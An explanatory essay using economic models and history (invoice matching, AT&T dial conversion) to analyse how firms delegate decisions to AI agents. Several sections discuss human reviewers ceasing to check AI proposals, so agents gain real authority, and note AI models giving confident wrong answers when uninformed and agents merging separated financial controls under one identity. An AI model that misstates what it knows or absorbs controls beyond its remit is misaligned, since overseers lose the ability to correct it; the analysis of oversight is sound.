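# Why firms leave automatable work in place, and what that predicts for delegating decisions to AI agents

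## What counts as automatable work left in place, and what it means to delegate a decision

Firms often keep people on work that a machine could do. Economists, historians and sociologists have studied this in telephone exchanges, factories and offices, and they disagree about the causes. The causes matter again because firms are now deciding how much to hand over to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as sending a message or changing a file. If something other than the machine's ability kept people at the work in the past, it may also slow the handover of decisions to AI agents or shape which decisions firms hand over.

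Accounts payable, the work of paying a company's suppliers, is an ordinary example of automatable work left in place. When an invoice arrives, a clerk does a "three-way match", comparing it with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy, and at what price) and the receiving record (what the warehouse took in). If the documents agree, the clerk approves the invoice for payment. If they don't, the invoice becomes an "exception" and somebody has to find out why. Software has been able to make this comparison for decades, and the research firm Forrester (2026) shortlisted 15 leading providers of it. Yet in *The State of Accounts Payable Market Report 2026* (2026) from SSON, a trade network for back-office managers, most organisations put their level of accounts-payable automation below 20%.

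Automatable work left in place is work that people still do although the firm knows of an available technology that could do it. For example, a company may have clerks match and approve routine invoices by hand even though it knows about, and could buy, software that does the matching. The clerks' matching counts even if the company has worked out that the software would cost more than it saves. The definition excludes tasks that no current machine can do and tasks that could be automated only with technology the managers have never heard of.

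"Automating" invoices may mean that a machine can process them, that the firm uses it to do so, or that the machine may decide without approval. Using it for some of the work is adoption, which leaves open who decides. Delegation means that the firm lets a person or an AI agent make a decision without case-by-case approval. A company can run every invoice through an AI agent and still have a clerk approve each payment, while another can let a crude rule in its accounting system pay the rent every month without review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a highly capable system can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and that a weak one can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. The paper treats autonomy as something a designer chooses.

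### Five explanations for the clerks

The owner wants invoices paid correctly and cheaply. The head of accounts payable may want that too, but she also runs a department of twelve, earns a salary that reflects its size, and doesn't want to spend a year installing software. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Someone (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has different interests and knows things the principal does not. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the subordinate sometimes recommends a project because it brings private benefits, helps a career or takes less effort. To avoid automating, the head of accounts payable need only report that the software isn't ready, because the owner has never matched an invoice and can't easily tell whether she is right.

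Or the clerks may know things that are not in the software. For example, they may know that one supplier always bills freight separately, and that another rounds its weights, so a small difference in weight on its invoices doesn't matter. This is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not put into words and may be unable to. Clerks may also do invisible work, which is needed to keep a process running but appears in no job description or process chart, such as ringing the warehouse about a missing receipt. *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026), a talk for accounts-payable managers, gives rough benchmarks in which the share of invoices that become exceptions rises from 8% without automation to between 12% and 18% with it. Part of the rise comes from better detection of real errors, and part from strict tolerances that replace a clerk's judgment that an invoice is close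 enough.

A finance director who knows all this, and wants the software anyway, may still hold back. The union may threaten a strike over the clerks' jobs, or the head of purchasing may withdraw support on another matter. Political cost is what a decision-maker loses in support, status, staff or labour peace by automating. It overlaps with conflicting interests, since a manager who loses staff also loses standing. One way to separate them is to imagine that the owner learns everything the manager knows. If the manager was only hiding a good option, the owner would then order the change, but a threatened strike would remain an obstacle.

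Other departments can also delay automation. This happens when tasks are interdependent, meaning that changing one is worthwhile only if others change with it. Ford's old accounts-payable process, in a summary by James R. Martin, required the accounting department to match 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receipt record and the invoice. According to another summary, *Business Process Reengineering*, the staff spent most of their time on mismatches. Ford eliminated the invoice and had a computer match three items between the order and the receipt record. That required cooperation from the people who placed orders and the people on the receiving dock, all of whom worked outside accounts payable. Software that only helped the clerks do the old matching faster would not have removed the mismatches.

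Firms may also leave automatable work in place because automating it would not pay. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) gives the textbook rule that a firm should invest when the expected gains exceed the costs of adoption, and adds that those costs include lost output during the change and the time people need to learn. The gains depend heavily on scale. For companies that sell products, Scheer rates $5 an invoice as excellent for a manual department and $2 as excellent for an automated one. A company with 1,000 invoices a month that went from $5 to $2 would save $36,000 a year, from which it would have to recover the cost of installing the software and connecting it to an old accounting system. With 100,000 invoices a month, it would save $3.6 million a year. The small company may have kept its clerks because it calculated that automation would not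 pay.

This last explanation is a rival to the others because it doesn't require any friction inside the firm. Interdependence is the most similar of the others, but it applies when a wider redesign would have been profitable even though the software alone would not.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and whoever has the information usually holds it. Aghion and Tirole built an economic model on this distinction. Suppose a finance director must sign every payment run, and a clerk draws up a list of 400 invoices for her to approve. She may strike out any line, but she has not seen the documents, and guessing which lines to remove would probably do more harm than signing. She therefore signs, which leaves the real authority with the clerk. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping,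 and in their account it is a sensible response to ignorance when the two people's aims are not too far apart.

If an AI agent draws up the list instead, the formal arrangement stays the same. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same argument that AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep the sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test of whether an approval has substance. The person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. A director who has ten minutes to approve 400 lines fails this test, whether a person or an AI agent prepared them.

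The people who make a company's decisions can differ from those with documented authority even before the company uses any AI agents. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives an invented example in which staff rely on someone with no formal authority in the system to make decisions about discounts. An AI agent that took its permissions from the documented roles would comply with company policy but miss the person who actually decides.

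### A ladder of authority for the invoice case

A firm can give an AI agent more or less to do with the same invoice. Five arrangements cover most of the range.

| Rung | What the AI agent does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Reads the invoice and fills in the payment form | Makes the match, decides and pays |
| Recommends | Makes the match and advises paying, holding or querying | Decides and pays |
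| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment and sends it once the clerk agrees | Approves or refuses each payment |
| Acts unless stopped | Schedules the payment and sends it on the due date | May block it before then |
| Acts alone within limits | Pays any matched invoice under, say, $5,000 from a known supplier | Handles the rest and checks samples afterwards |

Delegation begins at "acts unless stopped", because from that rung up nobody approves each payment. Real authority, however, depends on how closely the clerk checks. A clerk who accepts every recommendation unread has already lost real authority at "recommends". One who watches the schedule closely and blocks bad payments still has a good deal of it two rungs higher.

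Published scales divide the range differently. Feng and his co-authors name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts analysis and recommendation on a single level. It then goes straight from action after approval to autonomous action within set limits, with no level for an agent that acts unless stopped. This gap is unfortunate because silence and consent are easy to confuse in a busy office. Above autonomous action, the paper adds a level at which an AI agent may pass bounded authority to subordinates.

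The limits on what an agent may do matter as much as the level of delegation. A company might let an AI agent pay small invoices alone, require approval for large ones, and allow it only to draft a change to a supplier's bank details. Bacudo's *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (2026) describes a similar product already on sale, which can match invoices against purchase orders, execute payments and ask a person when a decision falls outside preset limits. Another reason for caution has little to do with accuracy. Companies traditionally divide financial duties so that nobody can both create a supplier and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, purchasing and payments can put those separate controls under one identity.

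### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents can now work in the programs clerks already use. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes a model that operates ordinary business applications without a redesign of the workflow, even applications with no interface for other software. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. A May 2026 notice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Those tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly software work. METR cautions that most jobs are messier and draw on context and tacit knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

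Accounting is harder for AI models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models 160 bookkeeping tasks set in invented companies. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. The top score has since reached 71.5% on a revised set of 100 tasks, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, though the best models still complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try. Models may also leave a supplier unpaid when a payment fails and the system's reply doesn't make that clear. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure on 15 models with freely downloadable weights. On the twelve tasks that required changing a record, the models together succeeded in 70 of 180 attempts under normal conditions, but in only 14 of 180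 when the change had not gone through and the reply left this unclear.

Unreliability may be reason enough to keep a person in charge of closing a company's books. It is a poor explanation for leaving routine matching to people, because Ford's computers were doing that long before AI agents existed. A model's ability also doesn't determine how much authority it gets. OpenAI's business products let a company require approval before consequential actions, and GPT‑6 Astra came to large customers switched off until an administrator enabled it. Two firms can therefore give the same model quite different powers over the same kind of invoice. There is little research on how they should choose. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, a project now recruiting executives for interviews, describes the empirical evidence as limited.

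### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model can show when a sensible owner would leave clerks in place, and what change in circumstances would lead the owner to replace them. We have to observe real companies to know whether they are in those circumstances. Historical cases provide some of this evidence, and because their outcomes are known, a historian can follow a technology for fifty years and see what else had to change before firms adopted it. But there are few such cases, and they involve technologies, such as the switchboard, that differ from AI agents.

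Field experiments come closest to isolating a cause. Researchers might offer the matching software to a randomly chosen half of a group of companies, or offer it to all of them and guarantee half the clerks their jobs. Apart from chance variation, any difference in adoption between the halves is then the effect of the offer or the guarantee. That effect is established only for those companies and that software, and an experiment that varies only the offer may not show why some companies refused it.

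To learn why a firm leaves automatable work in place, someone has to observe the work. A researcher who sits with the clerks for months will notice phone calls to the warehouse that aren't on any process chart. But she can't tell from one office how common such calls are, or whether the company would have automated the work without them.

Company records cover far more decisions. They can include every override, meaning a person's decision to set aside an algorithm's recommendation, and they show what people did rather than what they later claim to have done. They don't show motive, though. The log entry looks the same whether a clerk overrides a match because she knows something about the supplier or because she is protecting her job. If researchers can see what happened next, they can at least check whether the overrides improved the results.

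In survey experiments, researchers ask managers to make the choice directly and randomly vary one detail of the AI agent or the situation. This shows which details affect stated preferences, but it is less realistic than an actual decision because managers don't risk money or staff by answering. Ordinary surveys are better for judging how widespread a practice is, provided the respondents know. Scheer reports that 70% of accounts-payable leaders believe their department performs above average, which the benchmark data contradict. Usage records don't rely on self-assessment, but a log of an AI agent preparing a payment may not show whether anybody read it before it went out.

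## Economic models of unused automation and of who decides

The textbook rule for investment can be written out exactly once future savings are valued in today's money. Under this break-even rule, a firm should buy a machine that saves g a year for T years, at an interest rate of r, if:

g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)^T > purchase cost + adjustment cost

The small company with 1,000 invoices a month would save $36,000 a year by automating. Over five years at 10% interest, those savings are worth about $136,000 today. If the software, its installation and the work lost during the changeover cost $150,000 in total, the company should keep its clerks. Economists who study unused automation usually start from a machine whose savings exceed its cost and ask what could still keep the firm from using it.

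One obstacle to automation is that a buyer may not know which tasks the machine does well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI tool to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, with the long spans sagging dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the span they are standing on averages 6.8 metres. Someone who will accept an average of up to 6 metres is therefore right to stay off, even though the plain average looks safe. The spans stand for gaps between the tasks that the tool has mastered, and a user's tasks fall more often into the wide gaps. A user who could tell which answers to trust would profit from using the tool for those tasks alone, even where relying on it for everything would not break even.

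### When an employee has to report on the machine

Suppose a firm would gain 100 after all costs from a machine if it is good, and lose 150 if it is bad. The owner can't tell which it is and thinks the odds are even, so buying it without knowing would lose 25 on average. He asks the head of accounts payable, who can tell. Adopting the machine would leave her worse off by 10 whether it is good or bad, perhaps because her department would shrink. Her salary is the same whatever she reports, so she reports that the machine is bad, and the owner doesn't buy it. If it was good, the firm misses out on 100 because she wanted to avoid losing 10.

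The owner could fix this by promising to pay her slightly more than 10 if the firm adopts the machine and it proves good. Recommending a good machine would then leave her slightly better off, and the firm would keep about 90. Recommending a bad one would still cost her 10, so she would advise against it. The payment has to depend on how the machine performs, because if the owner paid for any favourable report, she would recommend bad machines too.

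It may seem odd that an owner who understands her position listens to her at all. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, offer an explanation, which they developed after soccer-ball makers in Pakistan left a money-saving cutting tool unused. In their model a worker earns a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item, and knows which of three types a new technology is:

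| Technology | Does the owner want it? | Does the worker want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, and no cheaper to run | No | No |
| Slower, but cheaper overall | Yes | No |
| Faster, at the same cost per item | Yes | Yes |

The worker recommends only the faster technology. When the worker calls a technology bad, the owner knows it may be useless or may actually be the cheaper one. Given those odds, he does better to reject it, and following the worker's advice at least gets him the faster machines. So he can be fully aware of the worker's bias and still reject a technology that would have been profitable.

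The owner may never have thought of offering the conditional payment, or he may have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble, because changing how people are paid has a fixed cost. If he puts the chance of a good machine at 5%, the promise is worth 5% of 90, or 4.5, so a fixed cost of 5 is enough to put him off. Atkin and colleagues suggest several sources for this cost. Workers may regard the standard piece rate as fair and resent exceptions, or demand higher rates elsewhere. They may doubt the promise, since they do the work before the results are known and the owner would then save money by not paying. An owner may also have good reason to leave piece rates alone, because workers who expect a rate cut will hide any faster method they discover. Atkin and colleagues think that most owners knew about conditional pay but considered useful inventions too rare to justify it. They add that ignorance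 would produce the same behaviour, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

The example also assumes the owner knows her loss is 10, but she could claim it is 60. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), note that when neither side knows what a deal is worth to the other, some worthwhile deals will fail under any bargaining procedure. Deals can fail even with full information. In a game they describe, two people each demand a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than a dollar. One stable outcome is that each demands the whole dollar. An owner and a union dividing a gain of 100 could likewise each demand all of it and get nothing.

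Payments also have limits. If twelve people would each lose 10, compensating them all would cost 120, more than the machine brings in. An owner who ignored their losses would still want the machine, but if those losses are counted, the firm is right not to automate the work.

### Linked changes and lobbying

The break-even rule can lead to the wrong decision when each department applies it separately. Suppose new matching software would lose the firm 20 on its own, because the receiving desk would still send in incomplete records. Reforming the receiving desk would lose 30 on its own, because the clerks would still match by hand. Together the two changes would gain 100. The head of accounts payable rejects the software, and the head of the warehouse rejects the reform. Neither has miscalculated or misled anyone, but the firm forgoes the gain of 100.

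Automating one task can also make the remaining tasks more expensive. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025), a firm doesn't know which tasks its workers dislike and must avoid overloading them. It lets them choose among different mixes of work, which reveals their preferences. Suppose a clerk prefers matching to ringing suppliers. If software takes over the matching, the firm has less of it to offer in exchange for making calls, so the calls may cost it more. This happens only when workers' preferences are sufficiently hidden; when the firm knows them fairly well, automating one task makes the others cheaper. The basic model holds the workforce and wages fixed, so it applies best to the period soon after a change.

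An executive with authority over every department could order all the linked changes at once, but people would then lobby that executive. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the time people spend trying to sway a decision for their own benefit, the bad decisions that sometimes result, and whatever the firm gives up to limit this behaviour. If three managers each spend time worth 40 arguing over a machine that would gain the firm 100, the firm ends up 20 worse off even if it makes the right choice.

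Milgrom and Roberts argue that no firm can count on an executive to intervene only when it helps. Anyone with the power to make good interventions can also make bad ones, and a person who may gain a lot from a bad one will lobby for it. The firm can tolerate the lobbying, or it can restrict the executive's power and lose some good interventions. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, traces the lobbying to employment contracts, which usually don't compensate people for decisions made after they were hired. He concludes that firms should limit discretion most over decisions that redistribute a lot among employees but matter little to the organisation as a whole.

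A rule that the company reviews its accounting software only every five years fits this description. In year two, an outsider would see clerks doing work that cheap software could do, and might blame inertia. But the rule may prevent lobbying that would have hurt the company more than the delay does. Influence costs are hard to test because a researcher has to estimate how much lobbying would have happened without the rule.

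### Disagreement can also cause too much adoption

The frictions described so far all hold automation back, and earlier models of resistance to change reached similar conclusions. Joshua Gans reviews two of them in *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*. In a 1998 model by Schaefer, lobbying works best during large changes, so firms avoid such changes unless their survival depends on them. Dow and Perotti argued in 2013 that a market leader's goodwill gives opponents of change something to damage, so new firms have an advantage in adopting radical technology.

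Gans objects that a technology with losers inside the firm must also have winners there, who can cause trouble if the firm rejects it. His model has two divisions, A and B. For example, suppose each would earn 40 alone but earns 60 because they work together. A new technology would use only B's resources and earn V. Division A would go back to working alone, and the changeover would cost each division 10. The firm earns 120 today and would earn V + 40 − 20 after the change, so it breaks even at V = 100. Division B would earn V − 10, so it gains once V passes 70. If V is between 70 and 100, B's manager wants a technology that would make the firm poorer.

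In this model a manager who doesn't get the preferred decision performs less well, and this costs the firm some fraction of what the manager feels deprived of. The effect on adoption depends on whose grievance costs more:

| Fraction for A's manager | Fraction for B's manager | The firm adopts if V is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 90 |

When the fractions are equal, the firm makes the same choice it would make without any disagreement, though the bad feeling still costs it money. When B's manager can do more damage, the firm will adopt a technology worth 95, which lowers its earnings from 120 to 115. Compensation doesn't help here, because paying A's manager the full 30 that division A loses would cost more than the grievance, which costs only a fraction of 30.

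The result depends on a strong assumption, that people resent missing a gain they never had. Gans acknowledges that losing something one already has may hurt more, which would push firms back towards too little adoption. His examples of premature adoption include Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, which offered films over the internet in the early 2000s before enough homes had broadband, though he doesn't claim to know that internal politics was the cause. Still, one can't conclude that AI agents are profitable just because a firm is enthusiastic about them, or that something is wrong just because it has kept its clerks.

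### Aghion and Tirole's model of authority

To study who decides, Aghion and Tirole model a principal and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. Neither knows at first what any project is worth, but each can put effort into finding out.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | What the principal gains from the project she likes best |
| α | The fraction of B she gets, on average, from the project the subordinate likes best |
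| E | The probability that she learns what the projects are worth, which rises with her effort |
| e | The same probability for the subordinate |
| b | The subordinate's private benefit from the project he likes best |
| β | The fraction of b he gets, on average, from the project she likes best |

If the principal keeps formal authority, her payoff before the cost of her effort is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

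With probability E she is informed, chooses her own favourite and gets B. Otherwise, if the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she rubber-stamps it, which on average brings her αB. If she delegates formal authority, her payoff is:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

When the subordinate has the right to decide, he gets his way whenever he is informed, and his boss's information matters only when he has none. Whichever of them has that right, they do nothing if neither is informed.

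With B = 100, α = 0.9 and e = 0.95, the subordinate is nearly always informed and wants roughly what the principal wants.

| | E = 0.3 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Her payoff if she keeps formal authority | 89.85 | 86.2 |
| Her payoff if she delegates | 87.0 | 85.75 |
| How often the subordinate's proposal goes through when she keeps formal authority | 66.5% | 90.25% |

The gap between the two payoffs equals Ee(1 − α)B. Formal authority matters only when both people are informed and may want different things. The right to overrule is worth 2.85 points at E = 0.3 and less than half a point at E = 0.05.

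On these figures, the principal should always keep formal authority if e is fixed. But delegation can raise e, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule gets to act on what he learns and so has more reason to find things out. Assuming the principal's own effort stays the same, e would have to rise from 0.95 to 0.9975 to make delegation worthwhile if she looks into 30% of decisions, but only to about 0.956 if she looks into 5%. A principal who seldom looks into decisions gives up little control by delegating, so a slight gain in the subordinate's initiative can justify it.

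### When the reviewer stops looking

Suppose the subordinate is an AI agent and the principal is a finance director. The director has the right to refuse any proposal, whether E is 0.3 or 0.05. But as E falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the share of decisions that follow the AI agent's proposal rises from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, so she gives up most of her real authority while keeping her formal authority.

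She may be right to cut her effort. By reducing it from E = 0.3 to E = 0.05, she loses about 3.6 on a decision worth 100. If reading the documents takes time worth more than that, she should stop. The value of looking also falls as the subordinate improves, because an extra unit of E is worth (1 − αe)B, which is 14.5 in the example. If α and e both rose to 0.99, it would be about 2, and she would lose only half a point from the same cut in effort. So the case for checking an AI agent weakens as the agent improves, at least on average.

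Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both lead a principal to check subordinates less closely. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. One who must decide before an opportunity passes will look only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. A company that puts AI agents on many processes at once to speed them up creates both conditions.

The principal can also let the subordinate act and review the decision afterwards. If reversing the decision is costly, she will do so only when leaving it in place would cost more. For example, if recovering a mistaken payment takes staff time worth 20, a reviewer who finds a mistaken payment of 15 should let it stand. Authority to act before review is therefore worth more to the subordinate, and riskier for the principal to grant, when actions are hard to undo.

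### How far the model fits software

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and their main argument for delegation is that it motivates the subordinate. A company can run an AI agent at full effort whether or not somebody may overrule it, so the agent's effort, e, stays the same when formal authority moves. Delegation also helps in the model because people will accept lower pay, or less control elsewhere, in exchange for decisions they care about. An AI agent working on a company's accounts doesn't bargain over its terms. Without these benefits, keeping formal authority is always at least as good as delegating it in the basic model, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as the reviewer stops checking decisions.

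A firm might still give up formal authority because approvals are costly. At E = 0.05, the right to overrule is worth about half a point on a decision worth 100. If waiting for approval loses the firm an early-payment discount worth more than that, it should let the AI agent pay without approval. Otherwise, the model suggests that firms will keep requiring sign-offs even after approvers have stopped checking decisions closely.

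In Aghion and Tirole's model, it is worth giving a boss slightly more subordinates than would otherwise be justified. An overworked boss can't interfere much, and her subordinates try harder because they know this. Giving a reviewer more AI agents than she can follow brings no such gain in effort.

Another difference is that a firm can punish a careless clerk by dismissing her or withholding her bonus, but an AI agent has no job or bonus to lose. When something goes wrong, a person or a company has to be responsible. Aghion and Tirole mention a legal argument that fits this case, which is that a boss who could have intervened should also be liable if the subordinate can't pay for the damage. A reviewer who faces that liability has more reason to check than the formula accounts for.

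The model also assumes that an uninformed subordinate admits it, but AI models often answer anyway. Gans describes systems that answer one question correctly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much like it. Suppose that the AI agent makes a proposal even when it is uninformed, and that approving such a proposal costs the firm 200. At E = 0.05, nobody is informed in 4.75% of cases, and the principal's payoff falls from 86.2 to about 76.7. An extra unit of E is now worth 24.5, up from 14.5. This changes the advice to the finance director, because checking a subordinate who sometimes bluffs is worth much more than checking one who only wants something slightly different. A firm that can't tell which kind it has should keep checking.

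Aghion and Tirole's firm also assigns authority once, at the start, although reliability becomes clearer over time. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats delegation as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated, and adjusts the weight as evidence comes in. In simulations, this policy beat simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but when the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly shifted weight back to the validated process did better. Blending works for quantities, such as the amount to invest in a fund, but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve an invoice. For those, a company could let an AI agent decide a share of the cases, such as 60% of its invoices.

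### Better AI and human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to ask what happens to people who still work alongside the AI. The AI searches on the principal's behalf. It has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, at no extra cost, and always picks the one the principal likes best. A human employee also searches, and the firm chooses whether the AI or the employee has the final say.

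The employee tries less hard as the AI improves, because effort makes less difference to the outcome. The paper compares this to falling asleep at the wheel. Effort drops further if the AI has the final say, since the employee's findings then count only when the AI has none. The payoffs below assume B = 100, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and a simple effort cost that the paper uses as an example.

| AI's chance of being informed (E) | Employee's chance if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides | Employee's chance if the employee decides | Firm's payoff if the employee decides |
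|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 0.75 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 83.6 | 0.6 | 86 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95.2 | 0.53 | 92.4 |

A free AI that is informed half the time makes this firm worse off, whoever decides. The AI has to be informed almost 90% of the time before it beats having no AI, and at about that level letting the AI decide also becomes better. The exact figures are not a forecast, because they assume an employee who learns everything when working alone, which overstates how well the human does and how much the firm loses. Athey and colleagues prove that a better AI always helps if the employee's aims are far enough from the firm's, or if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. How strongly real reviewers' effort responds is an empirical question.

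Where effort responds strongly, a firm might do better to deploy a weaker AI than it could, or even one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to keep it from deciding. A manager seems unlikely to propose this, and there are less perverse ways to keep people attentive. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. A firm could, for example, reward a payment reviewer for the errors she catches.

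Automation can also move authority between people. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) models an executive who divides resources between a new product and an existing one. The manager of the new product knows more but favours his own division. The output of automated tasks doesn't depend on how well the decision suits the division, so a badly informed decision does less harm. As automation spreads, the executive needs the manager's knowledge less and takes the decision back. The manager's reports also become less informative. In accounts payable, automating the clerks' work could therefore reduce the department head's authority even if none of her own job is automated. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim note that earlier studies disagreed about whether technology centralises decisions, and their model doesn't resolve that disagreement.

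### Reviewers and users who delegate too much

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person who reviews also bears the loss, but in most companies the reviewer is an employee. If checking a payment would save the firm 3.6 and take effort worth 2 to her, the firm wants her to check. But if she gets none of the 3.6, she'll approve the payment without reading it. The same principal-agent problem can keep a machine out of the firm when the employee who reports on it is protecting her job. Once the machine is in use, she or another reviewer may give it too much authority to save herself work.

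*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) also describes over-delegation, in which people let machines make some decisions that human input would have improved. Gans adds that users who can't see where a tool is reliable may use it for the wrong tasks and do by hand the ones it handles well. A firm could then delegate too much and automate too little in the same office.

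A firm can try to get reviewers to check by threatening to dismiss those who don't. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) shows how this threat can fail when many people use the same tool. In the model, a good tool raises a worker's output and a bad one reduces it to zero. Each worker can test the tool at a cost, but the test is sometimes wrong. Before seeing any results, the firm pays a bonus to workers who use the tool. It can later replace workers whose output failed, but replacements get more expensive as the cheap ones run out.

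Suppose a worker normally produces 1. A new tool raises output to 1.2 if it is good, which has probability 0.9, and reduces output to 0 if it is bad. A test of the tool is wrong one time in ten. Using the tool untested gives an average output of 1.08. Testing first gives 1.152, so the test is worth doing if it costs less than 0.072. When only a few workers can use the tool, the firm can credibly threaten to replace any who fail, so they test. Once enough workers can use it, replacing them all would cost too much. The workers know this, so they skip the test, and with probability 0.1 they all fail together. A worker who learns that the tool is bad may keep using it, because they get the bonus first and won't be punished later.

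Tenev applies the model to the formula that banks used to price mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, which stayed in use although practitioners were complaining about it by 2006. The case fits the model, though he acknowledges that many other things contributed to the crisis. He also applies the model to generative AI, which so many kinds of worker can use that the firm's threat may fail. He warns that moving pay from bonuses to fixed salaries could make matters worse by loosening the link between pay and results. He suggests that the firm announce the order in which it would punish people, for example by seniority. The most senior person in any group of shirkers would then expect to be replaced, so she would test the tool. The next most senior would then be first in line and would have to test it too, and so on down the list.

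## Historical cases: telephone exchanges, factory motors, lifts and docks

AT&T, which dominated American telephone service from the 1880s to the 1980s, employed people to connect calls by hand until 1978, although Almon Strowger had invented a machine for the job in 1889. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to study why the change took so long. They think the need for related changes elsewhere in the business helps to explain the first 30 years of the delay. They attribute the next 60 mostly to the economics of small towns.

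AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it saved little and gave callers no better service than operators did. The machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install them in large cities with several exchanges, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. Norfolk, Virginia, got AT&T's first dial telephones in November 1919. By 1930, 32% of the company's telephones had dial service, and by 1940, 60% did. The last operators to be replaced worked on Santa Catalina Island, off California, which had about 2,000 residents.

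### What depended on the operator

When a caller in a large city picked up the telephone, a light came on at the exchange. An "A" operator asked for the number and passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other party. At busy times an A operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also monitored calls, timed them and wrote the tickets the company used to bill customers. Other operators looked up numbers, built long-distance connections and helped callers who had dropped a line or asked for a number that didn't exist.

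Much of the telephone business had developed around the operator. Companies used her tickets to bill customers. Telephones had no dial because callers spoke to her. The directory listed an exchange name followed by four digits, which callers could say aloud but not dial. The prices regulators had approved reflected a business whose main variable cost was operators' wages.

AT&T therefore had to redesign much more than the switch. One of the most important changes was adding letters to the numerals on the dial, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without this. Engineers also had to build partly mechanical switchboards to connect dial exchanges with manual ones. Each exchange needed new wiring and sometimes a new building, and each customer needed a new telephone and directory. AT&T taught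 people to dial through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations, and some resented having to dial. Exchanges hired temporary operators for the months before the changeover, and accountants had to move costs from wages to equipment.

AT&T's head office also had to win over the managers of its regional companies, who doubted that the machines were reliable or would save money. They may have been protecting their departments, or they may have been right about the early machines.

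### Why small towns waited

Switching calls by hand got harder as a city grew, because each new subscriber might want to call any existing one. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises roughly in line with the number of possible connections. On that assumption, a machine that reduces the cost per possible connection saves about a hundred times as much in a city with ten times as many subscribers.

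The formula is probably too steep, since most pairs of subscribers never ring each other. Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce national figures in which the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had opened a dial exchange. These are national averages, so costs could still have been rising in the biggest cities. AT&T was worried about finding enough operators. According to an internal memorandum of 1930, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities at the current rate of growth.

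Local newspapers nearly always announced a town's changeover, because readers had to know when to start dialling. By reviewing more than 26,000 newspaper pages and adding an AT&T list of large cities, Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 cities that had switched at least partly by April 1940. They then matched these dates to census records. Size was by far the best predictor of which cities had switched:

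| City's rank by size in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
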